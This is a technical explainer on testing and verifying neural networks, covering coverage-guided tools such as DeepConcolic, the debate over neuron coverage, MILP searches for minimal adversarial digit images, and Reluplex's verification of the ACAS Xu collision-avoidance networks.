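Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with the tool from *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that introduced neuron coverage. DeepXplore uses gradient search and needs several networks trained for the same task. Both tools started from a single random image. Sun and colleagues used a machine with 24 processor cores and 125 GB of memory, set a limit of 12 hours and averaged coverage over at least ten runs. The table gives the neuron coverage each tool reached, with DeepXplore limited to one kind of image change at a time.

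| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L-infinity distance | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, number of changed pixels | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepXplore finished in seconds. The LP version of DeepConcolic reached higher neuron coverage than DeepXplore's best setting, by 15 percentage points on MNIST but by less than two on CIFAR-10. DeepConcolic's best CIFAR-10 result came from the version without an LP. High neuron coverage is also easy to reach, as the earlier experiment with 25 altered digits showed.

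The next table gives the share of tests that were adversarial. Sun and colleagues counted only those within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 or with at most 100 changed pixels.

| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, changed pixels | CIFAR-10, changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | – | – |
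| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

For sign-sign and boundary coverage, the researchers started from 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons. They left out sign-sign coverage with the changed-pixel distance because the global optimisation took too long.

Neuron coverage produced some adversarial examples at the smallest possible distance, one grey level or one pixel. Sign-sign coverage is much more demanding, yet on MNIST only one test in 5,000 was adversarial, and the closest example was about 31 grey levels away. In the CPLEX experiments on ten digit classifiers, the same criterion had given rates of 5.8–18.9%. The networks, seeds and choice of pairs all differed. DeepConcolic favours condition neurons that are already close to switching, so its new images may stay closer to the old ones and keep their labels more often.

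The ranking of the criteria also changes from column to column. With the L-infinity distance, the share for neuron coverage was about 70 times that for boundary coverage on MNIST, but only about a tenth of it on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria with several distance measures. The results also make it hard to tell which criterion a tester should choose for a new network.

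DeepConcolic can work with requirements that don't mention individual neurons. For example, it can look for two nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs. Such a pair shows that c is not a Lipschitz constant of the network, meaning a limit on how fast its output can change. DeepConcolic searches for these pairs without an LP or gradients. Around one MNIST image, the highest ratio of output difference to input distance among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. A high ratio is itself evidence that the network is sensitive near that image, whereas a newly activated neuron may have no effect on the label.

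### Other tools for symbolic execution

DeepCheck (2018) and NeuroSPF (2021) translate a trained network into an ordinary program so testers can apply symbolic execution to it. DeepCheck uses the path an image takes through the program to identify important pixels and to look for cases where altering only one or two pixels changes the label. NeuroSPF generates Java code for Symbolic PathFinder, an existing symbolic-execution tool. DeepConcolic was still limited to feed-forward classifiers in 2021, according to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), though much of its approach could extend to networks that predict numbers.

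### The dispute over coverage

The three tests of the toy network reach 100% neuron coverage, and the network labels all of them "yes". But the label changes to "no" just beyond (0.525, 0.275), at a distance of 0.325 from the seed. The search missed this change because full coverage requires b only to be on, and the label doesn't change unless b exceeds 0.25.

The case for coverage is an analogy with software, where tests cannot reveal an error in a line of code that they never run. *DeepXplore* applies the same reasoning to neurons. In its experiments, all 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary test sets leave much of a network untested.

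In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) reject the analogy between program coverage and network coverage. Coverage works for programs partly because inputs that run the same code tend to pass or fail together. The criteria for networks divide the space of neuron values into small parts, and Li and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are spread throughout these parts, while natural inputs are very sparse. If so, a tool that searches for label changes will find adversarial examples whether or not it increases coverage. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the faults found by high-coverage test suites mainly to the adversarial search.

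They also examined natural test sets with different numbers of misclassified inputs and found no correlation between that number and coverage, though they call this work preliminary. DeepConcolic partly tests their argument, because its search ignores labels. Six of the ten adversarial shares in its results were below 1%, which fits their explanation, but the 13.93% for neuron coverage on MNIST fits less well.

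*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) replies that its own results refute those experiments. It measures which combinations of values occur in the data, and argues that this amounts to coverage of the network's input layer. This argument supports checking whether a dataset is varied enough, but does little to support neuron coverage or sign-sign coverage, which concern the hidden layers.

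Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two standard gradient attacks that rewards evenly spread neuron values, which raises neuron coverage. They applied the attacks to six image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. By varying the weight of the new term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each.

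They calculated the correlation between coverage and the attack's success rate for each network, each attack and each of four thresholds for counting a neuron as activated. Only 2 of these 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. The average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. Part of this fall is probably unrelated to coverage, because any second objective would make an attack less effective at changing the label. The result is most relevant to tools that optimize for both objectives at once, as DeepXplore does.

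Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. By two common measures of realism, 44 of 64 correlations had the wrong sign, and only one was strong and in the right direction. The labels became less varied too. In one experiment, the researchers started with 30 images of each digit and raised neuron coverage by about 40%, and the network then labelled 45% of the images "8". Images of eights activate many neurons in this network, so making other digits resemble an eight is an easy way to raise coverage.

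*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which retraining on coverage-driven tests raised coverage without a matching improvement in the networks. A gradient attack was also more effective than the coverage-driven tool.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used natural images and counted each group of similar misclassified images as one fault, to avoid counting the same weakness hundreds of times. Across five networks and four datasets, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

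A measure called geometric diversity did correlate with faults. A separate, pretrained network produces a list of features for each image, and the measure is the volume these lists span, which is larger when the images differ more. Testers can use it to choose images for labelling without running the network under test, but it doesn't generate new images.

Youcheng Sun, DeepConcolic's first author, co-wrote *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which found that many structural criteria are not sensitive to a test suite's functional diversity or its ability to detect defects. This is strong evidence against scoring test suites by coverage, since one of the people reporting it had developed such criteria.

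The evidence is weaker for some criteria than for others. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that criteria based on neuron outputs do not correlate with errors on natural inputs, but that surprise coverage does correlate with error detection. Surprise coverage measures how far a test's neuron values are from those of the training data.

Another difficulty with neuron coverage is that it depends on the chosen threshold. In the 2025 experiments by Li, Mao and colleagues, the same test images covered 99.95% of the neurons in a 54-layer network at a threshold of 0.3, but only 20.36% at 0.9.

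In 2026 the dispute turned to what coverage should measure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object to judging a coverage criterion by whether adversarial examples raise its score. In ordinary software, a single test that crashes a program may cover little code, while a large suite of passing tests covers a lot. Coverage can thus show what a suite has left out even if it doesn't predict how many faults the suite will find.

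Much of their paper concerns a newer criterion called NLC, which measures how much the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Its score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's developers count only tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42%.

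They also compared test sets on 101 mutants, which are networks with deliberately introduced faults. The CIFAR-10 test set detected 44, and images with small adversarial changes that left the original network's predictions intact detected 46. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it contradicts the assumption that they must be worse. Kim and colleagues would prefer to compare criteria on real faults, but note that no comprehensive benchmark of such faults exists.

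In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage criteria to five transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so most of the added coverage came from the inputs being new, not from the errors. Using coverage to guide generation produced slightly more adversarial inputs, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. The criteria were better at measuring variety. Coverage tracked the distribution diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance of categories in 30. Ren and colleagues conclude that testers should weigh these modest benefits against the computation required on large models.

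The concolic loop can also be guided by measures other than coverage. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, also alternate between running a network and calling a solver, but they rank branches by the associated neurons' estimated influence on the network's current prediction. They tested three small transformers and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, allowing 15 minutes per image and a change to only one input value. Their tool changed the label in 60% of 500 cases, compared with 15% for an evolutionary search without access to the network's internals.

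That baseline is weak, since a gradient attack can also use the network's internals. A comparison on one transformer isolates the effect of the ranking. Taking branches in the order they arose succeeded in 56% of cases. Ranking them by influence raised this to 60% and cut the median time by 51%, so the ranking mainly saved time.

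## Adversarial digits from an exact integer program in CPLEX

*Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) uses CPLEX to compute the smallest change that makes a network misclassify a handwritten digit. Its integer program lets each ReLU be on or off, so the search is complete. The LPs in DeepConcolic and in the CPLEX coverage tests copy most of their activation pattern from an existing input, so they miss test inputs with other patterns. However, the complete search was practical only for networks with a few dozen hidden neurons.

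### Encoding a ReLU with one binary variable

A ReLU receives a weighted sum u and outputs max(0, u). Fischetti and Jo split u into a positive part x and a negative part s:

u = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

If u is 3, x should be 3 and s should be 0. If u is −2, x should be 0 and s should be 2. In both cases x is the ReLU's output. However, these constraints also allow x = 5 and s = 2 when u is 3, because adding the same amount to both parts leaves their difference unchanged. The model must therefore force one of the parts to be zero. Minimising x + s would do this, but it would also change the problem by favouring inputs that keep the weighted sums small.

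Fischetti and Jo add a variable z that can only be 0 or 1. With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" (they use the opposite convention), the rules are:

- If z = 1, then s = 0.
- If z = 0, then x = 0.

CPLEX accepts such if-then rules directly, as indicator constraints. It can also turn them into ordinary inequalities if it has limits on u. If u always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the inequalities are:

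- x ≤ U·z
- s ≤ −L·(1 − z)

When z is 1, the second inequality forces s to zero and the first has no effect, since x never exceeds U. When z is 0, the first inequality forces x to zero and the second has no effect. Such inequalities are called big-M constraints because the large constant is traditionally written M. Any constants that are large enough give a correct model.

A max-pooling layer needs more binary variables. To make x the largest of several values, the integer program constrains x to be at least as large as each of them. It also has one binary variable per value. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, and x may not exceed the corresponding value. Average pooling is already linear, so it needs no binary variables.

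Two groups had published similar encodings a few months earlier. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) used CPLEX to measure how much change in its input a classifier tolerates. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) used Gurobi to check whether a network can ever produce a given output. Gurobi took less than a second to find a situation in which a network trained to balance a pole on a cart pushes the wrong way.

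### An exact search on the toy network

The toy network from the first section has two ReLUs, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and outputs y = a − 2b + 0.5. Starting from the seed (0.6, 0.2), a MILP can find an input with y ≥ 1 because it covers all four triangles, while an LP restricted to the seed's triangle cannot.

Both weighted sums lie between −1 and 1 on the unit square, so every big-M constant is 1. The objective is to minimise the total change to the two inputs. Branch and bound then needs three steps:

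1. **Relaxation.** With the binary variables free to take any value from 0 to 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.56), a total change of 0.36. The relaxation gives a the value 0.58 there, but its real value is 0.16. The real network's output is well below 1, so this input is no use as a test.
2. **Neuron a off.** Now y cannot exceed 0.5, so this branch has no solution.
3. **Neuron a on.** The smallest total change is 0.7, for example at (0.6, 0.9), where the real network's output is exactly 1.

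No branches remain, so 0.7 is the proven minimum. The input (0.75, 0.75) has the same total change, but spreads it over both values.

### The smallest change that produces a chosen wrong digit

For the digit experiments, Fischetti and Jo chose the wrong label in advance by adding five to the correct digit and dropping any tens, so the network had to classify a 0 as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. They also required the wrong label's output to be at least 1.2 times every other output.

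The objective is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Each pixel j has a variable dⱼ, with −dⱼ ≤ new value − old value ≤ dⱼ, and CPLEX minimises the sum of these variables. An L-infinity objective depends only on the largest change, so changing more pixels by the same amount does not increase it. With L1, every change adds to the total, so the best solution often concentrates on the most influential pixels. In many of the published examples, changing two or three pixels is enough to make the network mislabel the digit.

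The model as written applies a ReLU to the last layer too, so the ten outputs can all be zero. This satisfies the 20% rule without favoring the intended label, because zero is at least 1.2 times zero. The published examples do get the intended labels, but a fixed margin, like the one Bastani and colleagues used, would be safer.

An exact optimum is the smallest change over all activation patterns, whereas the LP of Bastani and colleagues can overestimate this minimum. The minimum applies only to the chosen wrong label and the 20% lead, so another wrong label may need a smaller change.

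Testers can also add any linear condition on the pixels, neurons or outputs. Fischetti and Jo ran a second version in which no pixel could change by more than 0.2, and CPLEX then altered more pixels by smaller amounts. They mention that testers could also limit the number of changed pixels. DeepConcolic could not express this count in an LP, but a MILP can with one more binary variable per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image.

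If the conditions are too strict, the MILP has no solution, which proves that no input meets them. The network's constraints alone always have a solution, because any image determines the values of all the neurons. So if the version with the 0.2 limit is infeasible, no image within that L-infinity distance of the seed gets the chosen label with the required lead.

The same integer program can maximise a hidden neuron's output instead of changing the label. On a network with 24 hidden neurons, CPLEX solved each of these problems within a second. A preliminary gradient search often failed to find any input that activated the neuron. Solving the program exactly shows whether such an input exists, which a tester needs to know before counting an inactive neuron as a gap in coverage. The maximising images had no recognisable pattern, so they did little to explain what the neurons respond to.

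### Why loose bounds slow branch and bound

The constants L and U don't affect which solutions are correct, but they determine how much the relaxation can overstate a neuron's output. If a neuron's weighted sum lies between −2 and 3, the constraints are x ≤ 3z and s ≤ 2(1 − z). At u = 0, the real output is 0, but the model only requires x and s to be equal within these limits. When z is 0.4, both limits are 1.2, so the relaxation allows an output of 1.2. With bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, the most it allows is 0.25, at z = 0.5.

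Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, give the general formula. For a weighted sum u, the relaxation allows any output from max(0, u) up to

U(u − L) / (U − L)

On a graph, the upper limit is the straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U). This line and the ReLU's graph enclose a triangle. Looser bounds make the triangle larger. With L = −10,000 and U = 10,000, the relaxation allows an output as high as 5,000 at u = 0.

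Errors add up from layer to layer. If ten neurons can each output a value 1.2 too high and feed the next layer with weights of 1, the next weighted sum can be 12 too high. The relaxation then finds "adversarial" images that need almost no change, even though the real network labels them correctly. Because it underestimates the required change so badly, branch and bound can discard very little of the search and has to keep splitting.

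Even the best possible L and U leave some slack when a neuron has several inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the neuron outputs 0, but the big-M relaxation allows 0.25. A tighter formulation removes this error, but Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo (2024) point out in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* that it needs either many more variables or a number of inequalities that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

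### Tightening the bounds one layer at a time

MILP solvers compute bounds for each neuron by passing the range of the inputs through the layers. Fischetti and Jo found that these bounds can be rather inaccurate, so they computed better ones before starting the search. They go through the network from the first hidden layer to the last and do the following for each neuron:

1. Remove all the other neurons in its layer and all later layers from the model.
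2. Solve the remaining MILP twice, once to maximise the neuron's positive part and once to maximise its negative part.
3. Use the two results as the neuron's bounds in every later problem.

If CPLEX runs out of time on one of these subproblems, the bound it has proved so far is still valid but looser. The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other, so several machines can solve the subproblems for a layer in parallel.

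Adding a neuron with weighted sum a + b − 1.2 to the toy network shows how much the subproblems can tighten bounds. Since a and b each range from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.8. An LP relaxation of the first layer lowers this to 0.3. Solving the exact MILP shows that a + b never exceeds 1, because a is large only when x₂ is high and b is large only when x₂ is low. The upper bound is therefore −0.2, so the neuron is always off and the model no longer needs a binary variable for it.

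Grimstad and Andersson compared the three approaches on ten random networks with 50 hidden neurons each. Their measure of looseness averaged 3.66 for interval arithmetic, 1.94 for LP relaxations and 1.26 for Fischetti and Jo's procedure.

Better bounds take time to compute, so they can slow down easy cases. Cheng and colleagues also used small MILPs to compute bounds, looking back two layers at a time, and told CPLEX to branch on early layers first. On one test with four hidden layers of 50 neurons, CPLEX finished in 65.5 seconds with these settings, but found no answer within an hour using either a constant of 10,000 or interval arithmetic. On an easy test with two hidden layers, the same settings raised the time from 0.3 to 18.7 seconds.

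*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) later found that LP relaxations are often good enough. On 96 MNIST networks, the LP bounds were mostly close to the exact ones and took much less time to compute, although their relative error grew exponentially from layer to layer. In searches for adversarial examples, those using exact bounds proved optimality most often, but those using LP bounds did better overall at getting within 1% of the optimum. Exact bounds gave the best results on the deepest networks, while even very crude bounds worked well on shallow ones.

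### Results with CPLEX 12.7

Fischetti and Jo trained five small digit classifiers with 93–96% accuracy. On a four-core laptop, they gave CPLEX up to 300 seconds per image to solve the adversarial problem for 100 images per network. In each cell below, the first figure is for the basic model and the second is for the model with tightened bounds. A node is one subproblem in the branch-and-bound search. The gap is the percentage difference between the best solution found and the lower bound CPLEX proved.

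| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Solved to optimality | Average gap | Average time (s) | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-8-8 | 24 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 1.0 / 0.6 | 1,903 / 552 |
| 8-8-8-8-8-8 | 48 | 97% / 100% | 0.2% / 0% | 48.2 / 7.5 | 77,878 / 11,851 |
| 20-10-8-8 | 46 | 64% / 100% | 11.6% / 0% | 158.5 / 12.1 | 228,632 / 20,309 |
| 20-10-8-8-8 | 54 | 24% / 98% | 38.1% / 0.7% | 263.0 / 43.9 | 282,694 / 68,563 |
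| 20-20-10-10-10 | 70 | 7% / 67% | 71.8% / 11.4% | 290.9 / 171.1 | 193,725 / 76,714 |

Networks with 104 hidden neurons in eight layers and with 186 in six layers took an hour or more. Sun and colleagues' single-pattern LPs took less than a second each on a network with 378 hidden neurons.

The average times understate the difficulty of the larger networks because an unfinished run counts as 300 seconds, however long it would have taken. With tightened bounds, the 67 solved runs on the 70-neuron network averaged about 108 seconds, but the time needed to solve the other 33 is unknown.

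The share of instances solved understates how useful the method is for testing. A run that reaches the time limit may already have found an adversarial digit and lack only the proof that no closer one exists. The journal version, *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization* (Fischetti and Jo, 2018), therefore includes runs with a one-hour limit that stop once the solution is provably within 1% of the optimum. On the 70-neuron network, 89 of 100 runs with tightened bounds reached this target, in 511 seconds on average, compared with 19 of 100 runs with the basic model.

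The times in the table also exclude tightening the bounds, which took 1,112 seconds for the 54-neuron network and 4,913 seconds for the 70-neuron one. The bounds hold for all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, so a tester has to compute them only once per network. Based on the average times, the tighter bounds would save as much time as they took to compute after about 41 images on the 70-neuron network.

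A faster version of the preparation works almost as well. Fischetti and Jo limited each subproblem to one second, which cut the preparation for the 70-neuron network to 73 seconds. CPLEX then solved 57% of the images, compared with 67% after the longer preparation and 7% with the basic model. The time saved on the first image alone made up for the 73 seconds.

### Growth with depth and width

The number of hidden neurons alone doesn't predict the solving time. The network with six layers of eight neurons has two more neurons than the 20-10-8-8 network, but CPLEX solved its problems about three times as fast with the basic model and 1.6 times as fast with tightened bounds. The 20-10-8-8 network's wider first layer may explain the difference, but the two networks also differ in depth, and Fischetti and Jo tested only one trained network of each shape.

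Two comparisons show the effect of depth more clearly. With tightened bounds, going from three layers of eight neurons to six raised the average time from 0.6 to 7.5 seconds. Adding a fifth layer of eight neurons to the 20-10-8-8 network raised the average from 12.1 to 43.9 seconds. In both cases the time grew much faster than the number of neurons, but two comparisons are too few to distinguish exponential growth from a steep polynomial. Only one comparison in the table shows the effect of width at equal depth, between the two networks with five hidden layers. Going from 54 to 70 neurons raised the average time with tightened bounds from 43.9 to 171.1 seconds, and the real increase is larger because a third of the runs on the wider network stopped at the time limit.

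With tightened bounds, CPLEX needed an average of 552 search nodes for the 24-neuron network, far below the theoretical worst case of about 16.8 million conceivable activation patterns.

Other experiments show that a limit of a few dozen neurons doesn't apply to every network or question. Lomuscio and Maganti solved a problem on a text classifier with 512 hidden neurons in about 40 seconds. But that network has only one hidden layer, they fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs, and they accepted any input that gave the required output instead of searching for the closest one. Fischetti and Jo, by contrast, let every pixel take any value from black to white, so more neurons can switch.

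Badilla and colleagues found that penalising large weights during training and removing tiny ones afterwards made exact bounds faster to compute. On networks prepared this way, Gurobi came within 1% of the optimum in some cases, even with two hidden layers of 800 neurons.

### Starting from a heuristic solution

For larger networks, Fischetti and Jo propose finding a first solution with a fast method such as gradient descent and then having the MILP solver improve it. The solver could use standard refinement techniques to search near that solution instead of over the whole problem. Running the network on an image gives the values of all the variables, whereas in many MILPs it is hard to find any solution to start from. The image must still meet the 20% rule, so the gradient search has to find an adversarial example first. Fischetti and Jo say in the journal version that they did not investigate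 this scheme.

Cheng and colleagues had already tried something similar, using smaller MILPs to find the first solution. They looked for an image that the network classifies with high confidence, computed the smallest change that makes this one image ambiguous, and gave the result to CPLEX as a starting point for the search over all images.

A good starting solution lets the solver discard some branches earlier, but it doesn't tighten the relaxation. Even if a tester in the toy search already knew that (0.8, 0.9) gives y of at least 1 with a total change of 0.9, CPLEX would still have to examine both branches to prove that 0.7 is the minimum. A heuristic start is therefore most useful to a tester who wants a close adversarial example but doesn't need proof that it is the closest.

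## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Fischetti and Jo's exact search for adversarial digits often ran out of time on a network with 70 hidden neurons. In the same year, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave exact answers to questions about networks with 300 ReLUs. Its algorithm delays deciding whether a ReLU is on or off as long as possible. The networks also had only five inputs, compared with 784 for a digit image.

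### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the drone whether to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) is nearby. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement for the table, and together these need less than 3 MB.

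Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two more quantities determine which network to use: the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

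Engineers had previously certified such a system partly by running 1.5 million simulated encounters. No finite number of simulations can rule out bad advice between the tested points that could cause a collision. An exact solver can either rule it out or return five numbers that describe a specific encounter. Engineers can replay that encounter in a simulator and retrain the network if the advice is wrong.

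ACAS Xu also largely avoids the oracle problem of image classifiers. Experts can specify the correct advice for a range of encounters, and they can check any single answer against the old table.

### Repair first, split later

Reluplex belongs to a family of programs called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. These combine a search over yes/no choices with a specialised solver, here one for linear inequalities. An ordinary SMT solver treats each ReLU as an either/or choice, which can lead to 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. Reluplex instead extends the simplex method so that ReLUs can be temporarily wrong:

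1. Give each ReLU one variable for the weighted sum it receives and another for its output. Start with values that satisfy the network's linear equations, and ignore the link between each sum and its output.
2. If a variable is outside its limits, move it back inside and adjust other variables so that the equations still hold.
3. Once all variables are within their limits, look for a ReLU whose output doesn't match its sum, and change one of the two to match. If this pushes another variable outside its limits, return to step 2.
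4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the search into an "on" case and an "off" case.
5. Stop when every limit and every ReLU holds, or when every case has ended in a contradiction.

The adjustments in steps 2 and 3 use the simplex method's basic operation, the pivot. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others, and the program can directly change only the variables on the right-hand side. A pivot rearranges an equation to put the variable that needs changing on that side.

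In the toy network from the first section, for example, the ReLU outputs are a = max(0, p) and b = max(0, q), where p = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and q = x₁ − x₂, and the network's output is y = a − 2b + 0.5. The task is to find an input with y ≥ 1.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | p | a | q | b | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with inputs and ReLU outputs at 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is below 1 |
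| Raise y to 1 by raising a | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | a should be 0 |
| Raise p to 0.5 by raising x₂ | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | x₂ is above 1 |
| Lower x₂ to 1 by raising x₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | nothing |

The search ends at (0.5, 1) without splitting on either ReLU. If the program had instead matched a to p in the third row by setting a back to 0, y would have dropped to 0.5 and the search would have returned to its starting point. The limit of five repairs prevents such a loop from continuing forever.

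Reluplex also tightens the limits on variables as it goes. Suppose the task is to find an input with y ≥ 2. Since p can be at most 1, a can be at most 1 and y at most 1.5, which proves, again without a split, that no such input exists. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter limits determined the state of all the others.

When a contradiction appears, the program identifies which split caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. It uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and checks the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are correct.

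### Comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues first gave several solvers eight easy problems on two of the networks, with a time limit of four hours. Each problem was to find an input that raises a particular output to at least a given value, and all eight had solutions.

| Solver | Type | Solved | Time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
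| Yices | SMT | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 of 8 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Gurobi | MILP | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU rules | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was the fastest solver when it could find an answer without splitting, but it timed out whenever it had to split. The MILP encoding put Gurobi at a disadvantage by using one very large constant for every ReLU, which slows branch and bound. Reluplex therefore beat a basic MILP encoding, but it might not have beaten one with tightened bounds.

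### What the solver proved and what it found

The main experiment tested ten properties. For each one, Reluplex searched for an input that violates it. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the property is proven to hold. The times below are averages per network.

| | Situation and required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours per proof |
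| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 8 minutes; 39 minutes |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs | 11 minutes |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proof | 5.4 hours |
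| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proof | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proof | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proof | 5.5 hours |

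Most of these properties also limit the other inputs. Property 3, for instance, covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles and speeds. Property 7 covers almost all of the network's possible inputs, which helps explain the timeout.

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network's advice disagreed with the lookup table, which confirmed a problem that engineers had also seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. The inputs did violate the property, but the property was too strict. A person still has to check whether a counterexample matters, even in a system as well understood as this one.

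Reluplex can also look for adversarial examples. For one of five test points, it found an input within an L-infinity distance of 0.05 that changes the network's advice, and proved that no such input exists within 0.025. Repeating the search at distances in between would locate the threshold more precisely. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by placing two copies of a network side by side and comparing their outputs on nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and worked only on small networks.

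### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz and colleagues also argued that no algorithm is likely to solve such problems quickly in every case, because finding an input with a required property is NP-complete. This means a correct solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

One of these problems is 3-SAT. It consists of true/false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The proof converts any such puzzle into a ReLU network:

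- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- "Not C" becomes 1 − C.
- Each clause becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of its three terms. This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. For "A or B or not C", it simplifies to 1 − max(0, C − A − B), which is 0 only when A and B are false and C is true.
- The output adds up the clauses. With m clauses, it equals m only if all of them are true.

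An input with output m therefore solves the puzzle, provided that every input is exactly 0 or 1. Network inputs can also be fractions, so the proof needs an extra component to exclude them. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the original component accepts every value from 0 to 1, which breaks the proof. For example, the clauses "X or X or X" and "not X or not X or not X" cannot both be true, but at X = 0.5 each has s = 1.5, so the network counts both as satisfied.

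Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues corrected the component differently in a later version.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that a solution can be checked quickly. The original proof checks an input by running the network on it, but does not show that the input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Their version instead checks an activation pattern, which fixes the state of every ReLU. An LP can then determine in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so does the number of patterns, and the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

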